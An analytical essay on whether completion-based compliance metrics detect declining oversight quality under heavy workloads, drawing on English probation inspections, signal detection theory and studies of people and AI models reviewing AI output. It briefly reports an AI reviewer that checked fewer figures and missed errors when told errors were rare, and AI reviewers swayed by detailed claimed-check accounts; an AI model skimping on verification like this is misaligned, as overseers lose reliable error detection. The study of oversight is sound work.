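# Whether compliance metrics detect degraded human oversight under heavy workloads

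## What oversight is for and what compliance metrics count

Human oversight is the practice of having a person check a decision, with the authority to change or stop it. For example, a senior probation officer countersigns a colleague's risk assessment, a judge reads a warrant application before the police may search a home, a content moderator decides whether a reported post stays online, and an official reviews an AI system's recommendation on a benefit claim. Organisations usually track this work with compliance metrics, which record whether a required step took place, was on time or left a document behind, but not whether the person checking noticed what was wrong. A typical metric is the share of supervision plans that staff finish by the deadline.

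A case from England shows the gap between what oversight is for and what compliance metrics count. In June 2021 a member of a probation court team interviewed Damien Bendall, who had committed arson the year before, and wrote a report with sentencing options for the judge. The author considered Bendall suitable for a curfew at the home of Terri Harris, and rated him a medium risk of serious harm to the public and a low risk to partners and children. In September he murdered Ms Harris and three children. HM Inspectorate of Probation's *Independent serious further offence review of Damien Bendall* found that the author had not spoken to Ms Harris, visited the property, made domestic abuse enquiries or taken account of past abuse claims. Managers and practitioners who handled the case afterwards took the rating "as a given". The inspectorate faulted the content of the report, and its published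 statement does not list a late or missing document among the failings. A record of mandatory steps would not have shown that the enquiries were missing, because domestic abuse and safeguarding checks were not compulsory before a court-ordered curfew.

Inspectors studied that case because it ended in murder, so it cannot show how common the pattern is. But routine inspection has found a milder form of it. HM Inspectorate of Probation's *Progress on previous recommendations* (2025), on probation work in north-east England, found that staff had received safeguarding and domestic abuse information at the start of the sentence in almost all cases. The domestic abuse information was insufficient in just under a third of cases, and the child safeguarding information in just under half of the relevant ones. Risk assessments were less accurate as a result, and some did not identify every victim.

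Anyone who relies on human review needs to know whether reviewers under a heavy load can keep completing every step on time while catching fewer of the problems they are there to catch. They also need to know whether the usual records (completion, timeliness, approval rates, review times and accuracy scores) would show this decline and, if not, which measurements would.

### The terms

The European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPS), the privacy regulator for the EU institutions, calls human involvement "meaningful" only when it improves the quality of decisions rather than serving as a procedural formality. Its *Human Oversight of Automated Decision-Making* (2025) calls oversight "effective" when it has a tangible good effect on outcomes, for instance by preventing harm. In *Keeping an Eye on AI*, Gaube, Langer and colleagues (2026) likewise judge oversight by how far it lowers the likelihood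 and severity of harm. They describe three ways to do this: taking over when the system fails, detecting its errors, and relying on it selectively enough that person and machine together may do better than either alone. Of these, detecting errors is the task that probation managers, judges and moderators share with people who check AI output.

A *fault* is whatever the reviewer is there to catch, such as an unsupported warrant application, a post that breaks the rules, an unaddressed risk, or an error in an AI output. *Oversight quality* is how well a reviewer finds faults and responds to them, as distinct from whether the review took place. The response matters as much as the finding. Before Joshua Jacques killed four members of a London family in April 2022, probation staff had information about a further arrest and his declining mental health. HM Inspectorate of Probation's *Independent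 serious further offence review of Joshua Jacques* (2024) found that they had not responded to it sufficiently.

Several rates are used to describe a reviewer's work. Suppose a moderator checks 1,000 posts, of which 50 break the rules. The *fault prevalence*, the share of all items that contain a fault, is 5 per cent. If she removes 40 of those 50, her *hit rate*, the share of faulty items she catches, is 80 per cent. If she also removes 19 of the 950 sound posts, her *false-alarm rate*, the share of sound items she wrongly flags, is 2 per cent. Her *flag rate*, the share of all items she rejects, changes or escalates, is 5.9 per cent (59 in 1,000), and her *approval rate* is the remaining 94.1 per cent. Ordinary records contain only the flag rate and the approval rate, and moderators with quite different hit rates can have the same flag rate.

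Measuring the hit rate requires knowing which items were faulty. One way to know is *re-review*, a second, independent judgement of an item, made without seeing the first decision where possible. Another is the *seeded error*, a known fault that the organisation places among the items under review to measure the hit rate directly.

*Caseload* is the number of cases or items a person holds. *Workload* is the time they demand relative to the time available, and it can be excessive when the caseload looks normal. HM Inspectorate of Probation's *The role of the senior probation officer and management oversight* (2024) describes managers who supervised no more than the designated number of staff and still struggled, partly because they also had to deal with absence meetings, health and safety checks and broken toilets. *Automation bias*, which applies only where a machine produces the work, is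 the tendency to accept a machine's output without enough checking or to miss what the machine has missed. Experimenters have measured it in radiologists, among others.

### Four kinds of measure

Arguments about whether oversight works often go wrong because people answer a question about one kind of measure with a figure for another. For example, a manager who is asked whether reviewers still catch faults might report that the team is fully staffed or that it cleared the queue. The table gives an example of each kind of measure for four roles.

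| Role | Resources | Completed steps | Quality of judgement | Later outcomes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Probation officer | Officers in post against the target number | Share of initial assessments finished by the deadline | Share of inspected cases in which the plan deals with the known risks | Reoffending; serious further offences |
| Judge reviewing a warrant | Judges on duty; minutes available per application | Share of applications decided the same day | Share of approved applications that a second judge finds adequately supported | Searches that find the evidence sought; evidence that a court later excludes |
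| Content moderator | Moderators on shift for each language | Share of reported posts decided within 24 hours | Hit rate and false-alarm rate, from expert re-review | Successful appeals; harm from posts that stayed up |
| Person checking AI output | Reviewer hours per thousand outputs | Share of outputs with a recorded human sign-off | Share of seeded errors that the reviewer catches | Complaints and corrections after release |

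Compliance metrics count completed steps, which is different from assessing the quality of judgement. HM Inspectorate of Probation's *Domain two case assessment rules and guidance* (2024), which sets out the questions that inspectors answer about a case file, illustrates the difference. "Was a report offered to the court when the case was sentenced?" is an information question, which mostly supplies background, and a clerk or a database query can answer it. "Does planning focus sufficiently on engaging the person on probation?" directly influences the rating, and somebody competent has to read the file to decide whether the focus is sufficient.

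Although oversight is meant to prevent harm, later outcomes are a poor test of it because they arrive late and change for other reasons. Proven reoffending in England and Wales fell for ten years up to March 2020 and then rose for four. HM Inspectorate of Probation's *National Inspection* (2025) attributes part of the rise to courts that were slow to process convictions after Covid-19, a delay unrelated to how well officers judged risk. Serious further offences, the specified violent and sexual crimes that people commit during or shortly after supervision, involve fewer than one in 200 of the probation caseload, so an officer can misjudge cases for years without one occurring. They can also occur in a careful officer's first month.

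Staffing figures have the opposite weakness, because they come early and describe only the resources reviewers have. The same national inspection noted modest improvements in recruitment, but its inspectors found that service delivery contributed effectively to keeping people safe in 18 per cent of the 165 cases they read.

### Why quality falls before completion

Somebody usually checks the completion figure for a required step, but a reviewer can put less thought into the step and still complete it. Suppose a reviewer works 480 minutes a day, and each item takes ten minutes to review properly or two minutes just to open, skim and sign. She can review up to 48 items a day properly. As the queue grows from 48 to 240 items, her reviews become steadily less thorough, but the completion rate stays at 100 per cent. It falls only when the queue passes 240.

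One probation worker told inspectors that interviewing a defendant, making the safeguarding checks, completing the assessment and writing the court report in one day was "barely achievable", even before a colleague checked the result. The Probation Service's metric for this work was the percentage of reports finished within the court's timescale. *The quality of pre-sentence information and advice provided to courts* (Kenton and Moore, 2020), as quoted by the blogger Russell Webster, says that the focus on speed had affected quality, and that inspectors were less likely to find oral reports sufficiently analytical and personal to the defendant than written ones. The comparison is only suggestive, because courts tend to adjourn for a fuller written report when a case is complex, so the two types cover different cases.

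People who lack the time to examine every option also take the first one that is good enough, which the economist Herbert Simon called satisficing in the 1950s. For a reviewer, that option is usually the answer already on the page. The managers who inherited Bendall's risk rating and left it unchanged behaved as Simon's account would predict, but the inspectorate also blamed inexperience and a lack of professional curiosity, and nobody can separate these causes in a single case.

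Attention declines over long periods of monitoring. In 1948 the psychologist Norman Mackworth published experiments in which people watched a pointer move round a dial and reported its occasional double jumps. Within about half an hour, they were missing more of them. The finding applies most to moderators and people who check AI output, because they review long runs of similar items with few faults. It applies less to probation officers, whose work is more varied.

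The remaining mechanism is organisational, in that staff who are short of time shift their effort to work that leaves a record. Senior probation officers told inspectors that practitioners asked them to log their oversight of cases as protection in case of a serious further offence. "There's a danger that we become checkers," one of them said. A 2020 review had calculated that countersigning assessments took up about a third of these managers' time, and another officer said that the amount "cannot be done properly". The officers interviewed had reason to complain, and the interviews include no count of missed faults. The inspectorate concluded that vacancies and inexperience added to the pressure but were not the primary reasons for inconsistent oversight, and that confusion over policy also contributed.

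The reviews that probation regions write after a serious further offence provide evidence linking volume to poor sign-off. HM Inspectorate of Probation (2024) reported that the teams responsible had difficulty providing the detailed process required, particularly given the number of reviews, and that regions had consequently signed off some inadequate reviews as sufficient. A year later, the Inspectorate's *Annual Report 2025* (2025) rated 53 per cent of the 90 reviews it examined as "Requires improvement", although a manager's countersignature is supposed to confirm that each one meets the standard. A backlog had also built up, so a timeliness metric would have shown a problem in this case. Heavy workloads leave visible figures unaffected only while reviewers can save time somewhere less visible.

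Three older arguments address much of this problem. The political scientist Michael Lipsky argued in *Street-Level Bureaucracy* (1980) that front-line officials such as police officers, teachers and welfare workers always face more demand than they can meet, so they ration attention and rely on routines, which become the policy the public actually receives. *Multitask Principal–Agent Analyses* (Holmstrom and Milgrom, 1991) models a worker with several tasks, some easier to measure than others. Rewarding the measurable task draws effort away from the rest, so a fixed wage can be the better contract even where good output measures exist. Goodhart's law, after a remark the economist Charles Goodhart made about monetary policy in 1975, holds that a statistical regularity tends to break down once someone uses it for control.

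These accounts depend on different things. Lipsky's routines appear wherever demand exceeds resources, with or without a target. Holmström and Milgrom's shift of effort occurs only when the measured task carries a reward or penalty, and fear of blame presumably works as well as pay. Goodhart's point is about the measure itself. Finished paperwork may once have been a fair sign of a careful officer, but it becomes a worse one when everyone's job depends on finishing it.

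### Why organisations count steps anyway

Compliance metrics count completion partly because the figures take little extra work to collect. A case management system produces them as staff do their work. The Probation Service's own tool for judging the quality of supervision takes a reviewer an hour and a half per case, so the plan is to examine one case per practitioner per year. Completion figures also allow comparison between offices, and they are hard to dispute because a date falls either before the deadline or after it. Quality scores are easier to dispute, and some senior probation officers told inspectors that the standards for rating assessments were unrealistic.

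Compliance metrics also catch outright neglect. After Jacques left prison, his supervising officer began an initial assessment but never finished it, and the system locked it automatically after 45 days. Any completion report would list that case. The service also has a dashboard that identifies cases no manager has looked at. Monitoring can change behaviour, too. HM Inspectorate of Probation's *A thematic inspection of work undertaken, and progress made* (2023) credits a national group's monitoring with raising the use of a domestic abuse risk tool from 49.6 to 67 per cent for current perpetrators. That increase doesn't show how good the extra assessments were. In the same inspection, only 28 per cent of the assessments sampled analysed the risk of domestic abuse clearly and thoroughly enough, according to the domestic abuse organisation Respect's *Survivors at risk*.

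The supervision of Jordan McSweeney, who murdered Zara Aleena in June 2022, nine days after leaving prison, shows what compliance metrics can and cannot detect. He had missed his probation appointments, and a manager took 48 hours to sign the papers recalling him to custody, when the guidance allowed 24. A timeliness metric registers that delay. HM Inspectorate of Probation's *Independent serious further offence review of Jordan McSweeney* (2023), which set the failings against a background of excessive workloads, found a more basic failing that a completion report would not show. Staff had classed him as a medium risk of serious harm when they should have raised the rating to high in February 2021. Inspectors could find such errors only by reading the case files, and in 137 medium-risk cases across six London areas, they judged that staff had underestimated the risk in 7 per cent.

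## Calculating what an ordinary compliance record can reveal

Two small calculations with invented numbers help show when a compliance metric changes as oversight gets worse, and by how much. One is about the time a reviewer has, and the other is about the items she flags.

### The time left for judgement

Suppose a probation officer has 2,200 minutes a week for her cases, and each case needs 25 minutes of recorded tasks, such as logging contact and updating the plan. She can spend the rest on judgement, which here means reading the file, questioning what people have told her and deciding whether the risk has changed. With 40 cases she has 55 minutes for each, which leaves 30 for judgement. With 60 cases, about 12 minutes remain. Her caseload has risen by half, but her time for judgement on each case has fallen by about 60 per cent because the recorded tasks still take 25 minutes per case.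 She can complete all the recorded tasks for up to 88 cases, at which point they fill the whole week.

How much this matters depends on how quickly she finds faults. Lijo (2026), in *Counting the Bandages*, models checking an AI draft as a search in which each further minute offers the same chance of finding a fault that is still there. More faults are therefore found in the early minutes than in later ones, and the hit rate is 1 − e^(−t/k), where t is the time spent and k is the average time needed to find a fault. If k is 18.6 minutes, the officer with 40 cases has a hit rate of 80 per cent. The table applies the same formula to larger caseloads.

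| Cases | Minutes for judgement per case | Recorded tasks completed | Hit rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 40 | 30 | 100% | 80% |
| 50 | 19 | 100% | 64% |
| 60 | 11.7 | 100% | 47% |
| 64 | 9.4 | 100% | 40% |
| 80 | 2.5 | 100% | 13% |
| 88 | 0 | 100% | 0% |
| 100 | 0 | 88% | 0% |

The hit rate has halved by the time an officer has 64 cases, but the completion rate doesn't fall until the caseload reaches 88. The completion rate therefore does reveal overload, but in this model it does so only once the officer has no time left for judgement. The caseload figure rises much earlier, and anyone who knows roughly how long the recorded tasks take can use it to estimate the time left for judgement without assessing any cases.

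The exact curve is a guess, but the hit rate falls on any curve where longer checks find more. Lijo's own evidence comes from a small experiment with an AI reviewer rather than people. When he told the reviewer that errors occurred a tenth as often as they did, it checked seven fewer of the nine figures in each brief. It then missed a wrong figure in 22.5 per cent of briefs, compared with none when it knew the true rate. It also worked faster, so its working time alone would have looked like an improvement.

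*Flow-by-Flow* (Naito, 2026) limits workload so that the number of items, multiplied by the time each needs for a review of the required depth, does not exceed the time available. If a case needs 55 minutes, the officer's limit is 40 cases rather than 88, and with a caseload between those numbers she is overloaded even though her completion record is perfect. Similarly, participants in a workshop exercise in *Design Considerations for Human Oversight of AI* (Faas, Kerstan and colleagues, 2025) had 20 minutes to check an AI system's grading of 82 student answers, or about 15 seconds per answer. Many tried to check every answer and found this ineffective and frustrating.

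### Where the time model is too simple

Real weeks vary, so completion may fall before the caseload reaches 88. An officer who loses one day in five to illness can complete the recorded tasks for only 70 cases that week. *Queue & AI* (Bartolucci and Vivo, 2026) uses a standard result from queueing theory that the average wait grows in proportion to ρ/(1 − ρ), where ρ is the share of capacity in use. If the officer always does recorded tasks first, they take up 45 per cent of her time at 40 cases and 91 per cent at 80, and the average wait for a recorded task becomes about twelve times as long. A timeliness metric would detect the longer wait if deadlines were tight, but might miss it if they were several weeks long.

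The officer can also shorten the recorded tasks, for example by copying last month's plan. If she gets them down to 15 minutes, completion stays at 100 per cent until she has 146 cases, so the metric starts to fall even later than it does in the model.

A more serious objection is that the recorded tasks may themselves contribute to the quality of oversight. A domestic abuse enquiry, for example, is mandatory in many cases and can reveal a risk that staff could not find by thinking about the file. If the recorded tasks alone revealed half of all faults, the hit rate could not fall below 50 per cent while staff completed them properly. But a task can be recorded as complete without being done properly. In the north-east England cases, the domestic abuse information was often present but insufficient. Completion therefore guarantees a minimum level of oversight only to the extent that someone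 has checked the content of the completed step.

Skilled staff may also work faster without missing more errors. Bartolucci and Vivo's model includes a reviewer's "verification skill", so an hour of a more skilled person's time removes a larger fraction of the errors. On the curve above, somebody who needs only three minutes on average to find a fault would catch nearly everything with 30 minutes per case and 98 per cent with 12. A better tool can have a similar effect. *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues, 2026) tested an interface that set out a task's requirements and the assumptions an AI agent had made. People found errors faster with it, and their accuracy didn't change meaningfully, although their confidence rose. This result is a reason not to treat short review times as proof of poor review. It doesn't show that overloaded people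 speed up harmlessly, because the researchers changed the interface rather than the workload.

Finally, the model assumes that an officer gives every case the same attention, but a sensible officer would not. If she could tell in advance that 20 of her 60 cases contained all the faults, she could spend 35 minutes on each of those and catch 85 per cent, more than she caught when she had 40 cases. Bartolucci and Vivo derive a similar result for congested workflows, where it becomes rational to let low-risk and medium-risk drafts through unchecked and also to spend less time on the risky ones. Whether this protects the hit rate depends on how accurately staff sort the cases. In probation, they sort largely by the recorded risk level, and an underestimated risk level is one of the faults they most need to find.

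### Why one flag rate fits several explanations

An organisation that doesn't measure time may still know how often its reviewers flag something. Some of the flagged items are faults that the reviewer caught, and the others are sound items that she flagged by mistake, so:

flag rate = (prevalence × hit rate) + ((1 − prevalence) × false-alarm rate)

Suppose a reviewer checks 10,000 items, of which 2 per cent are faulty. With a hit rate of 80 per cent, she flags 160 of the 200 faulty items, and with a false-alarm rate of 1 per cent, she flags 98 of the 9,800 sound ones. If her hit rate then falls to 40 per cent, she flags 80 faulty items and the same 98 sound ones. She now misses 120 faults instead of 40, while her approval rate rises from 97.4 to 98.2 per cent.

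A manager might not notice such a small change, or might put it down to chance. Even a manager who notices it would have several possible explanations.

| What happened | Prevalence | Hit rate | False-alarm rate | Flag rate | Faults missed per 10,000 items |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting point | 2% | 80% | 1% | 2.58% | 40 |
| Reviewer catches half as many faults | 2% | 40% | 1% | 1.78% | 120 |
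| Faults become half as common | 0.99% | 80% | 1% | 1.78% | 20 |
| Reviewer flags fewer sound items | 2% | 80% | 0.18% | 1.78% | 40 |
| Reviewer catches half as many faults and flags more sound items | 2% | 40% | 1.82% | 2.58% | 120 |

The organisation would see a flag rate of 1.78 per cent if its reviewer had deteriorated, if the work reaching her had improved, or if she had become better at leaving sound items alone. Her deterioration might also leave the flag rate unchanged, because a rise in the false-alarm rate from 1 to about 1.8 per cent would fully offset the missing hits. This could happen if she is hurried and begins to flag on superficial signs, or if she knows that her manager expects about 26 flags per thousand items and makes sure to supply them. Nobody can work out the cause from the flag rate alone, because the formula has three unknown quantities and the record contains only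 one number.

Checking the flagged items helps only partly. If the organisation finds that confirmed faults have fallen from 160 to 80, it can rule out that the reviewer merely stopped flagging sound items. It still can't tell whether the share of faults she catches has halved or the number of faults has, because it would confirm about 80 in either case. To find out, somebody has to recheck the items she approved or plant faults among them.

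Naito makes the related point that institutions respond only to the errors they detect. They can easily mistake a fall in confirmed faults for better work. Growth in volume can also hide a falling hit rate. If the number of items doubles to 20,000 while the hit rate halves, the reviewer still catches 160 faults but misses 240 instead of 40.

If an organisation has a good estimate of prevalence from another source, it can use the flag rate to work out the highest possible hit rate. If about 2 per cent of items are faulty and the reviewer flags only 0.5 per cent, she can't be catching more than about a quarter of the faults, even if every flag is correct. The organisation can't work out a useful minimum in the same way, because a reviewer who flags 2.58 per cent of items could be catching none of the faults.

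If prevalence and the false-alarm rate are both known and stable, the organisation can calculate the hit rate from the flag rate, because the hit rate is the only unknown left in the formula. At 2 per cent prevalence, each change of 0.1 percentage points in the flag rate corresponds to a change of five points in the hit rate. This makes the estimate sensitive to small errors. If the true false-alarm rate is 1.1 per cent and the organisation assumes 1 per cent, it will overestimate the hit rate by about five points. The method works better where faults are common. At 20 per cent prevalence, the same fall in the hit rate reduces the flag rate from 16.8 to 8.8 per cent, and false alarms would have to rise from 1 to 11 per cent to offset the drop in flags.

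### Sensitivity and threshold

The hit rate and the false-alarm rate have varied independently so far, but both come from the same person looking at the same evidence. Signal detection theory, a statistical account of decisions under uncertainty from the 1950s, links them. *Effective Human Oversight of AI-Based Systems* (Langer, Baum and Schlicker, 2024) applies the theory to people who oversee AI. It distinguishes *sensitivity*, which is how well a person can detect errors, from *response bias*, which is the person's tendency to report an error given the evidence they perceive. We can picture response bias as a threshold, the amount of evidence a reviewer needs before she flags an item.

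Imagine that every item strikes her as more or less suspicious. Faulty items look more suspicious on average, but the two groups overlap, and she flags everything above her threshold. In the simplest version of the theory, the impressions from each group form a bell curve, and the two curves have the same width. Sensitivity, written d′, is the distance between their peaks, in standard deviations. The threshold, written c, is measured from the point midway between the peaks, and a higher value means that she needs more evidence. Benk and Miller (2026), in *Same Performance, Hidden Bias*, give the formulas:

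d′ = z(hit rate) − z(false-alarm rate)

c = −0.5 × [z(hit rate) + z(false-alarm rate)]

Here z converts a percentage into a position on the standard bell curve, so 80 per cent becomes 0.84 and 1 per cent becomes −2.33. The reviewer in the flag-rate example started with a d′ of 3.17 and a c of 0.74.

Her hit rate can fall to 40 per cent in two ways. If she becomes worse at telling faulty items from sound ones but still flags 1 per cent of the sound ones, d′ drops to 2.07 and her flag rate is 1.78 per cent, as before. If she can tell them apart as well as ever but demands more evidence before flagging an item, d′ stays at 3.17 and c rises to 1.84. Her false alarms almost disappear, and her flag rate drops further, to 0.83 per cent.

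A heavy workload could plausibly lower a reviewer's sensitivity to faults or raise their threshold for flagging them. Sensitivity falls because a reviewer with less time gathers less evidence, and Gaube and colleagues list insufficient presentation time among the reasons overseers miss relevant cues. The threshold may rise because each flag creates more work, such as a written justification or a call to a colleague. Gaube and colleagues also warn of productivity targets that reward rapid acceptance of AI outputs. More time per item would help a reviewer who no longer notices faults, but it would do less for one who notices them and lets them pass because flagging takes extra work. In the second case, the employer would need to change the target or make flagging easier.

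Researchers studying sustained attention have had trouble with the same distinction. Skinner and Giesbrecht (2025) argue in *Beyond detection rate* that the usual measures of declining performance over a long watch obscure response bias. Mackworth's observers may have seen fewer of the pointer's jumps, or become more reluctant to report them.

The threshold can also move while overall performance looks the same. Benk and Miller asked 290 people whether sets of 16 words contained a given theme, and gave some of them recommendations from a simulated AI system that was right 70 per cent of the time. People who received recommendations needed less evidence to answer yes than those without them, but the two groups did not differ significantly in accuracy or sensitivity. An accuracy score would not have shown the change in the kind of error people made. Participants who knew more about the task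 had higher sensitivity, but their knowledge had no effect on the threshold. The participants were members of the public solving word puzzles in 20 trials, so we can infer little about professional reviewers from the size of the shift.

Chen, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Accuracy*, found a larger shift, although their reviewers were five AI models rather than people. Each model judged restaurant recommendations, half of them faulty, accompanied by accounts of the checks an assistant claimed to have made. These accounts varied in detail. The evidence exposing each fault was always visible, and the models caught nearly all the faults at every level of detail. But as the accounts became more detailed, the most susceptible model went from rejecting 58 per cent of the correct recommendations to rejecting 96 per cent. Because half the items were sound, this raised its flag rate by about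 19 points while catching almost no additional faults, so in this case a rising flag rate was not evidence of more careful review.

Signal detection theory also suggests that the hit rate depends on prevalence. *The Responsibility Quantification (ResQu) Model of Human Interaction with Automation* (2018) describes how to calculate the best threshold from sensitivity, prevalence and the value of each outcome. As faults become rarer, the reviewer should require more evidence before flagging. If her original threshold was the best one and the value of each outcome stays the same, halving prevalence from 2 to 1 per cent should lead her to raise the threshold until she catches 73 per cent of faults instead of 80. Lijo's model, in which the reviewer adjusts her checking time, implies a bigger drop, to 60 per cent. Her flag rate would be about 1.3 per cent in the threshold calculation and 1.6 per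 cent in Lijo's, both lower than the 1.78 per cent in the table. A manager who knew that faults had become half as common, but assumed that the hit rate had stayed the same, might wrongly conclude that the reviewer had become careless.

The best threshold also depends on the source of the work. *Beyond AI advice* (2026) models a person deciding whether to accept an AI system's advice. In the model, a tendency to accept the advice improves results when the system is more accurate than the person, but can worsen results when it is less accurate. A very high approval rate may therefore be appropriate for one system and negligent for another.

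All of these calculations assume that people agree on what counts as a fault. Langer and colleagues point out that anyone who applies the theory to unfair AI outputs must first choose a standard of fairness. The same difficulty arises in probation with a word like "sufficient". If a service tightens its standard so that 300 items in 10,000 count as faulty instead of 200, and the reviewer still flags the same 160 of them, her hit rate falls from 80 to 53 per cent.

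## Comparing completed tasks with inspected casework in probation

Probation in England and Wales provides real figures to compare with these invented ones, because two organisations measure the same work in different ways. HM Prison and Probation Service (HMPPS), the government agency that runs probation, publishes "service levels", many of which record whether staff completed a task or did so on time. HM Inspectorate of Probation, which is independent of HMPPS, reads case files, interviews the officers responsible and judges whether the work was good enough.

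### What the service levels count

HMPPS calculates the service levels largely from the case management system in which officers record their work. *Community Performance Annual, update to March 2025* (2025) compares 27 of them with targets for 2024–25. A typical one, as defined in the Ministry of Justice's *Judicial engagement (SL001)* (2026), is the share of supervised people to whom staff offered at least one in-person appointment in each calendar month. An officer can satisfy it with a brief, superficial meeting or an appointment that the person never attends.

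HMPPS met seven of the 27 targets. Four measured completed steps: initial appointments after release from prison, the recording of protected characteristics such as ethnicity, and the timeliness of both regular and emergency recalls to prison. The other three measured victims' satisfaction, settled accommodation for people on community sentences, and same-day cancellations of unpaid work. A count of targets met therefore mixes compliance metrics with outcomes and opinions.

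Some completion figures were also poor. Staff held 56.6 per cent of the handover meetings due before a prisoner's release, against a target of 95 per cent, and finished 37.2 per cent of the pre-release plans due in "enhanced" cases, against a target of 86.5 per cent. In the model of an overloaded officer, the completion rate for every recorded task stays at 100 per cent until she has no time left, but real tasks fail at different points. A handover meeting needs a prison officer, a community officer and the prisoner in the same conversation, so it is easier to miss than a form that one person can finish alone. Somebody who looked only at the 2024–25 figures for appointments and recalls would have thought the service was healthy, but the full list of figures showed these shortfalls.

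### How an inspector judges a case

*Caseloads, workloads and staffing levels in probation services* (Ball, Buckley and Moore, 2021) describes how inspectors assessed casework in 2018–19. They drew a random sample of people who had been under supervision for six or seven months, and matched it to the wider caseload by gender, type of sentence and risk level. For each case, an inspector read the file, interviewed the officer and, where necessary, spoke to others involved. The inspector then completed a standard form, using written guidance, to reach 12 summary judgements. These covered whether the work engaged the person, supported them to stop offending and kept other people safe at each of four stages of supervision (assessment, planning, delivery and review).

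The safety questions come closest to measuring oversight quality, because they concern risks the officer is supposed to notice and deal with. HM Inspectorate of Probation's *Dynamic Inspection of Public Protection in London*, which covers 102 cases that began in November 2025, shows what can go wrong at each stage.

- **Assessment.** The inspector asks whether the officer worked out who might be harmed and how. London staff often gathered information without analysing it, and in almost two-thirds of cases they had not analysed the risk to actual or potential victims.
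- **Planning.** A sufficient plan deals with the risks in the assessment and says what staff will do if circumstances change. In half of the cases, those contingency arrangements were missing or too weak.
- **Delivery.** The inspector looks for action on the plan, including work with the police and children's services. Staff had involved other agencies appropriately in just over half of the relevant cases.
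- **Review.** Officers should notice new information and adjust their approach. In almost two-thirds of the relevant cases, they had not done so where it was needed.

Inspection is a kind of re-review, but not a blind one, because inspectors see what the officer decided. They may also learn from the interview how busy she is, which could influence their judgement in either direction. The result is the share of cases in which the work was sufficient, not a hit rate, so an officer who missed one serious risk and an officer who missed four may both receive a "no".

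### The two records side by side

*Building an effective and resilient Probation Service* (2025), by the UK's public spending watchdog, the National Audit Office, reports that inspectors found an adequate assessment of the risk of harm in 28 per cent of cases in 2024, compared with 60 per cent in 2018–19. The table shows these findings alongside the service levels, including those in *Community Performance Annual, update to March 2026* (2026), and the results of HMPPS's own quality audits.

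| Measure | 2024–25 | 2025–26 |
|---|---|---|
| Initial appointments after release from prison | 95.5% | 96.6% |
| Initial sentence plans on time, supervised cases | 86.7% | 90.9% |
| Emergency recalls on time | 99.6% | 99.6% |
| Service levels on target | 7 of 27 | 8 of 26 |
| Risk of harm adequately assessed, inspected cases | 28% (calendar year 2024) | – |
| HMPPS audit of assessment and planning | – | Amber/Red (target Amber/Green) |
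| HMPPS audit of risk management | – | Amber/Red (target Amber/Green) |
| HMPPS audit of enforcement | – | Amber/Green (target Amber/Green) |

If the 86.7 per cent of cases with punctual plans and the 28 per cent with adequate risk assessments came from the same set of cases, at least about 59 per cent of that set would have had a punctual plan but an inadequate assessment of risk. This figure is only an illustration, because inspectors sampled a small share of cases over a slightly different period. But the gap is far too large for a difference of a few months to explain.

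Inspectors may expect more than HMPPS does, which could explain some of the gap between timeliness and quality. But the gap also appears in HMPPS's own audits, for which it set the standard itself. In 2025–26, staff finished 90.9 per cent of initial sentence plans on time, while the agency's auditors rated the quality of assessment and planning below target.

The audits also contain a counterexample, in which good timeliness accompanied good work. Staff handled almost all recalls on time, and the quality of enforcement, the work of responding when people break the conditions of their sentence or licence, met its target. Speed may be a large part of quality in recall, because a person who should be in custody remains in the community until somebody signs the papers, whereas finishing a sentence plan early doesn't by itself protect anyone.

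### Whether completion and quality moved apart

A difference between two figures in one year doesn't show that either has changed. The fall in adequate risk assessments from 60 to 28 per cent does suggest that quality declined. However, the National Audit Office warns that the comparison is limited because inspectors changed their methods after June 2021, when the government reunified a partly privatised service. Some of the fall could come from the new methods, and the published figures don't show how much.

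The share of targets met also fell. HMPPS met eight of 16 between July 2021 and March 2022. *Community Performance Annual, update to March 2024* (2024) gives ten of 26 for 2022–23 and nine of 26 for 2023–24, and the following year's figure was seven of 27. A reader of these totals would have seen performance declining in roughly the period when inspectors were finding poor casework, so the official metrics did not conceal the problem.

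However, HMPPS had raised its targets and changed the list of measures, and either change can lower the total even if staff complete as many tasks as before. Of the 17 service levels that HMPPS could compare between 2023–24 and 2024–25, 11 improved, as did 14 of 23 the following year. Its auditors rated overall service delivery Amber/Red every year from 2021–22 to 2023–24, and in 2025–26 gave the same rating to three of the five areas they audited. Completion was therefore mostly rising while audited quality stayed in the same band. The scale has only four colours, so quality could have risen or fallen somewhat without changing the rating.

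The evidence from London is more direct because the same inspectors considered both kinds of measure. They found that the region had improved notably against the national performance measures, and that stronger performance management had improved compliance. They did not find consistent improvement in assessment, planning, delivery or review. Staff told them that the better figures had raised morale, but leaders could learn little from those figures about whether officers were noticing more risks.

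A service can also complete more tasks by moving them to other staff. HM Inspectorate of Probation's *Dynamic Inspection of Public Protection in South Central region* describes a regional operations centre that wrote initial supervision plans for understaffed offices. Some of the plans did not analyse risk sufficiently, and supervising officers were unclear about what they had to do because they had not made the assessments and plans themselves. London had also moved some assessments, and the police and children's services checks, to central teams. This made key processes more timely, but in some cases officers understood the people they supervised less deeply. A central team's plan presumably counts towards the service level in the same way as an officer's own.

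Changes in who is counted can also affect the figures. Since April 2024, a policy called Reset has suspended routine contact in the last third of many sentences, and HMPPS now counts only people still under supervision in several service-level measures. In April 2024, 67.7 per cent of people had settled accommodation three months after release. Over the next 11 months, when the measure covered only supervised cases, the figure was 75.4 per cent. One month is a weak basis for comparison, but the share of people with housing on the day of release fell by two percentage points that year, so a sudden improvement in housing is unlikely to explain the difference. HMPPS doesn't report the difference as an improvement, but a manager who plotted the two figures together might.

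Not all the evidence points to a growing gap. HM Inspectorate of Probation's *Annual Report 2026* (2026) reports that scores for keeping people safe had risen in both regions that inspectors had revisited for a new public protection programme (Kent, Surrey and Sussex; and the East of England). Quality in those regions seems to have improved along with the national completion figures, although casework remained below a sufficient standard.

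### Region by region

HMPPS combines selected service levels with its quality audits in a scorecard, which gives each of the 12 regions a weighted total. A region needs 73.3 per cent of the available marks to be rated "good". It can ask a panel to reconsider its rating, as South Central successfully did in 2024–25. Wales and Greater Manchester were rated "good" in both 2024–25 and 2025–26, and the North West only in 2025–26.

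Inspectors gave a less favourable account of Wales. In 2025 they rated 19 local units across Wales, the North East and the East Midlands, and none was good or outstanding. Public protection was the weakest area in all three regions, and two-thirds of the cases fell short of the standards for it. In Wales, they found weak analysis and limited professional curiosity (the willingness to question and follow up what one is told). Court reports had too little analysis and major gaps in safeguarding information. But inspectors also found good initial assessments of what people needed to stop offending, a well-coordinated service for victims, and good compliance in unpaid work. Wales may really have performed well on much of what the scorecard measures.

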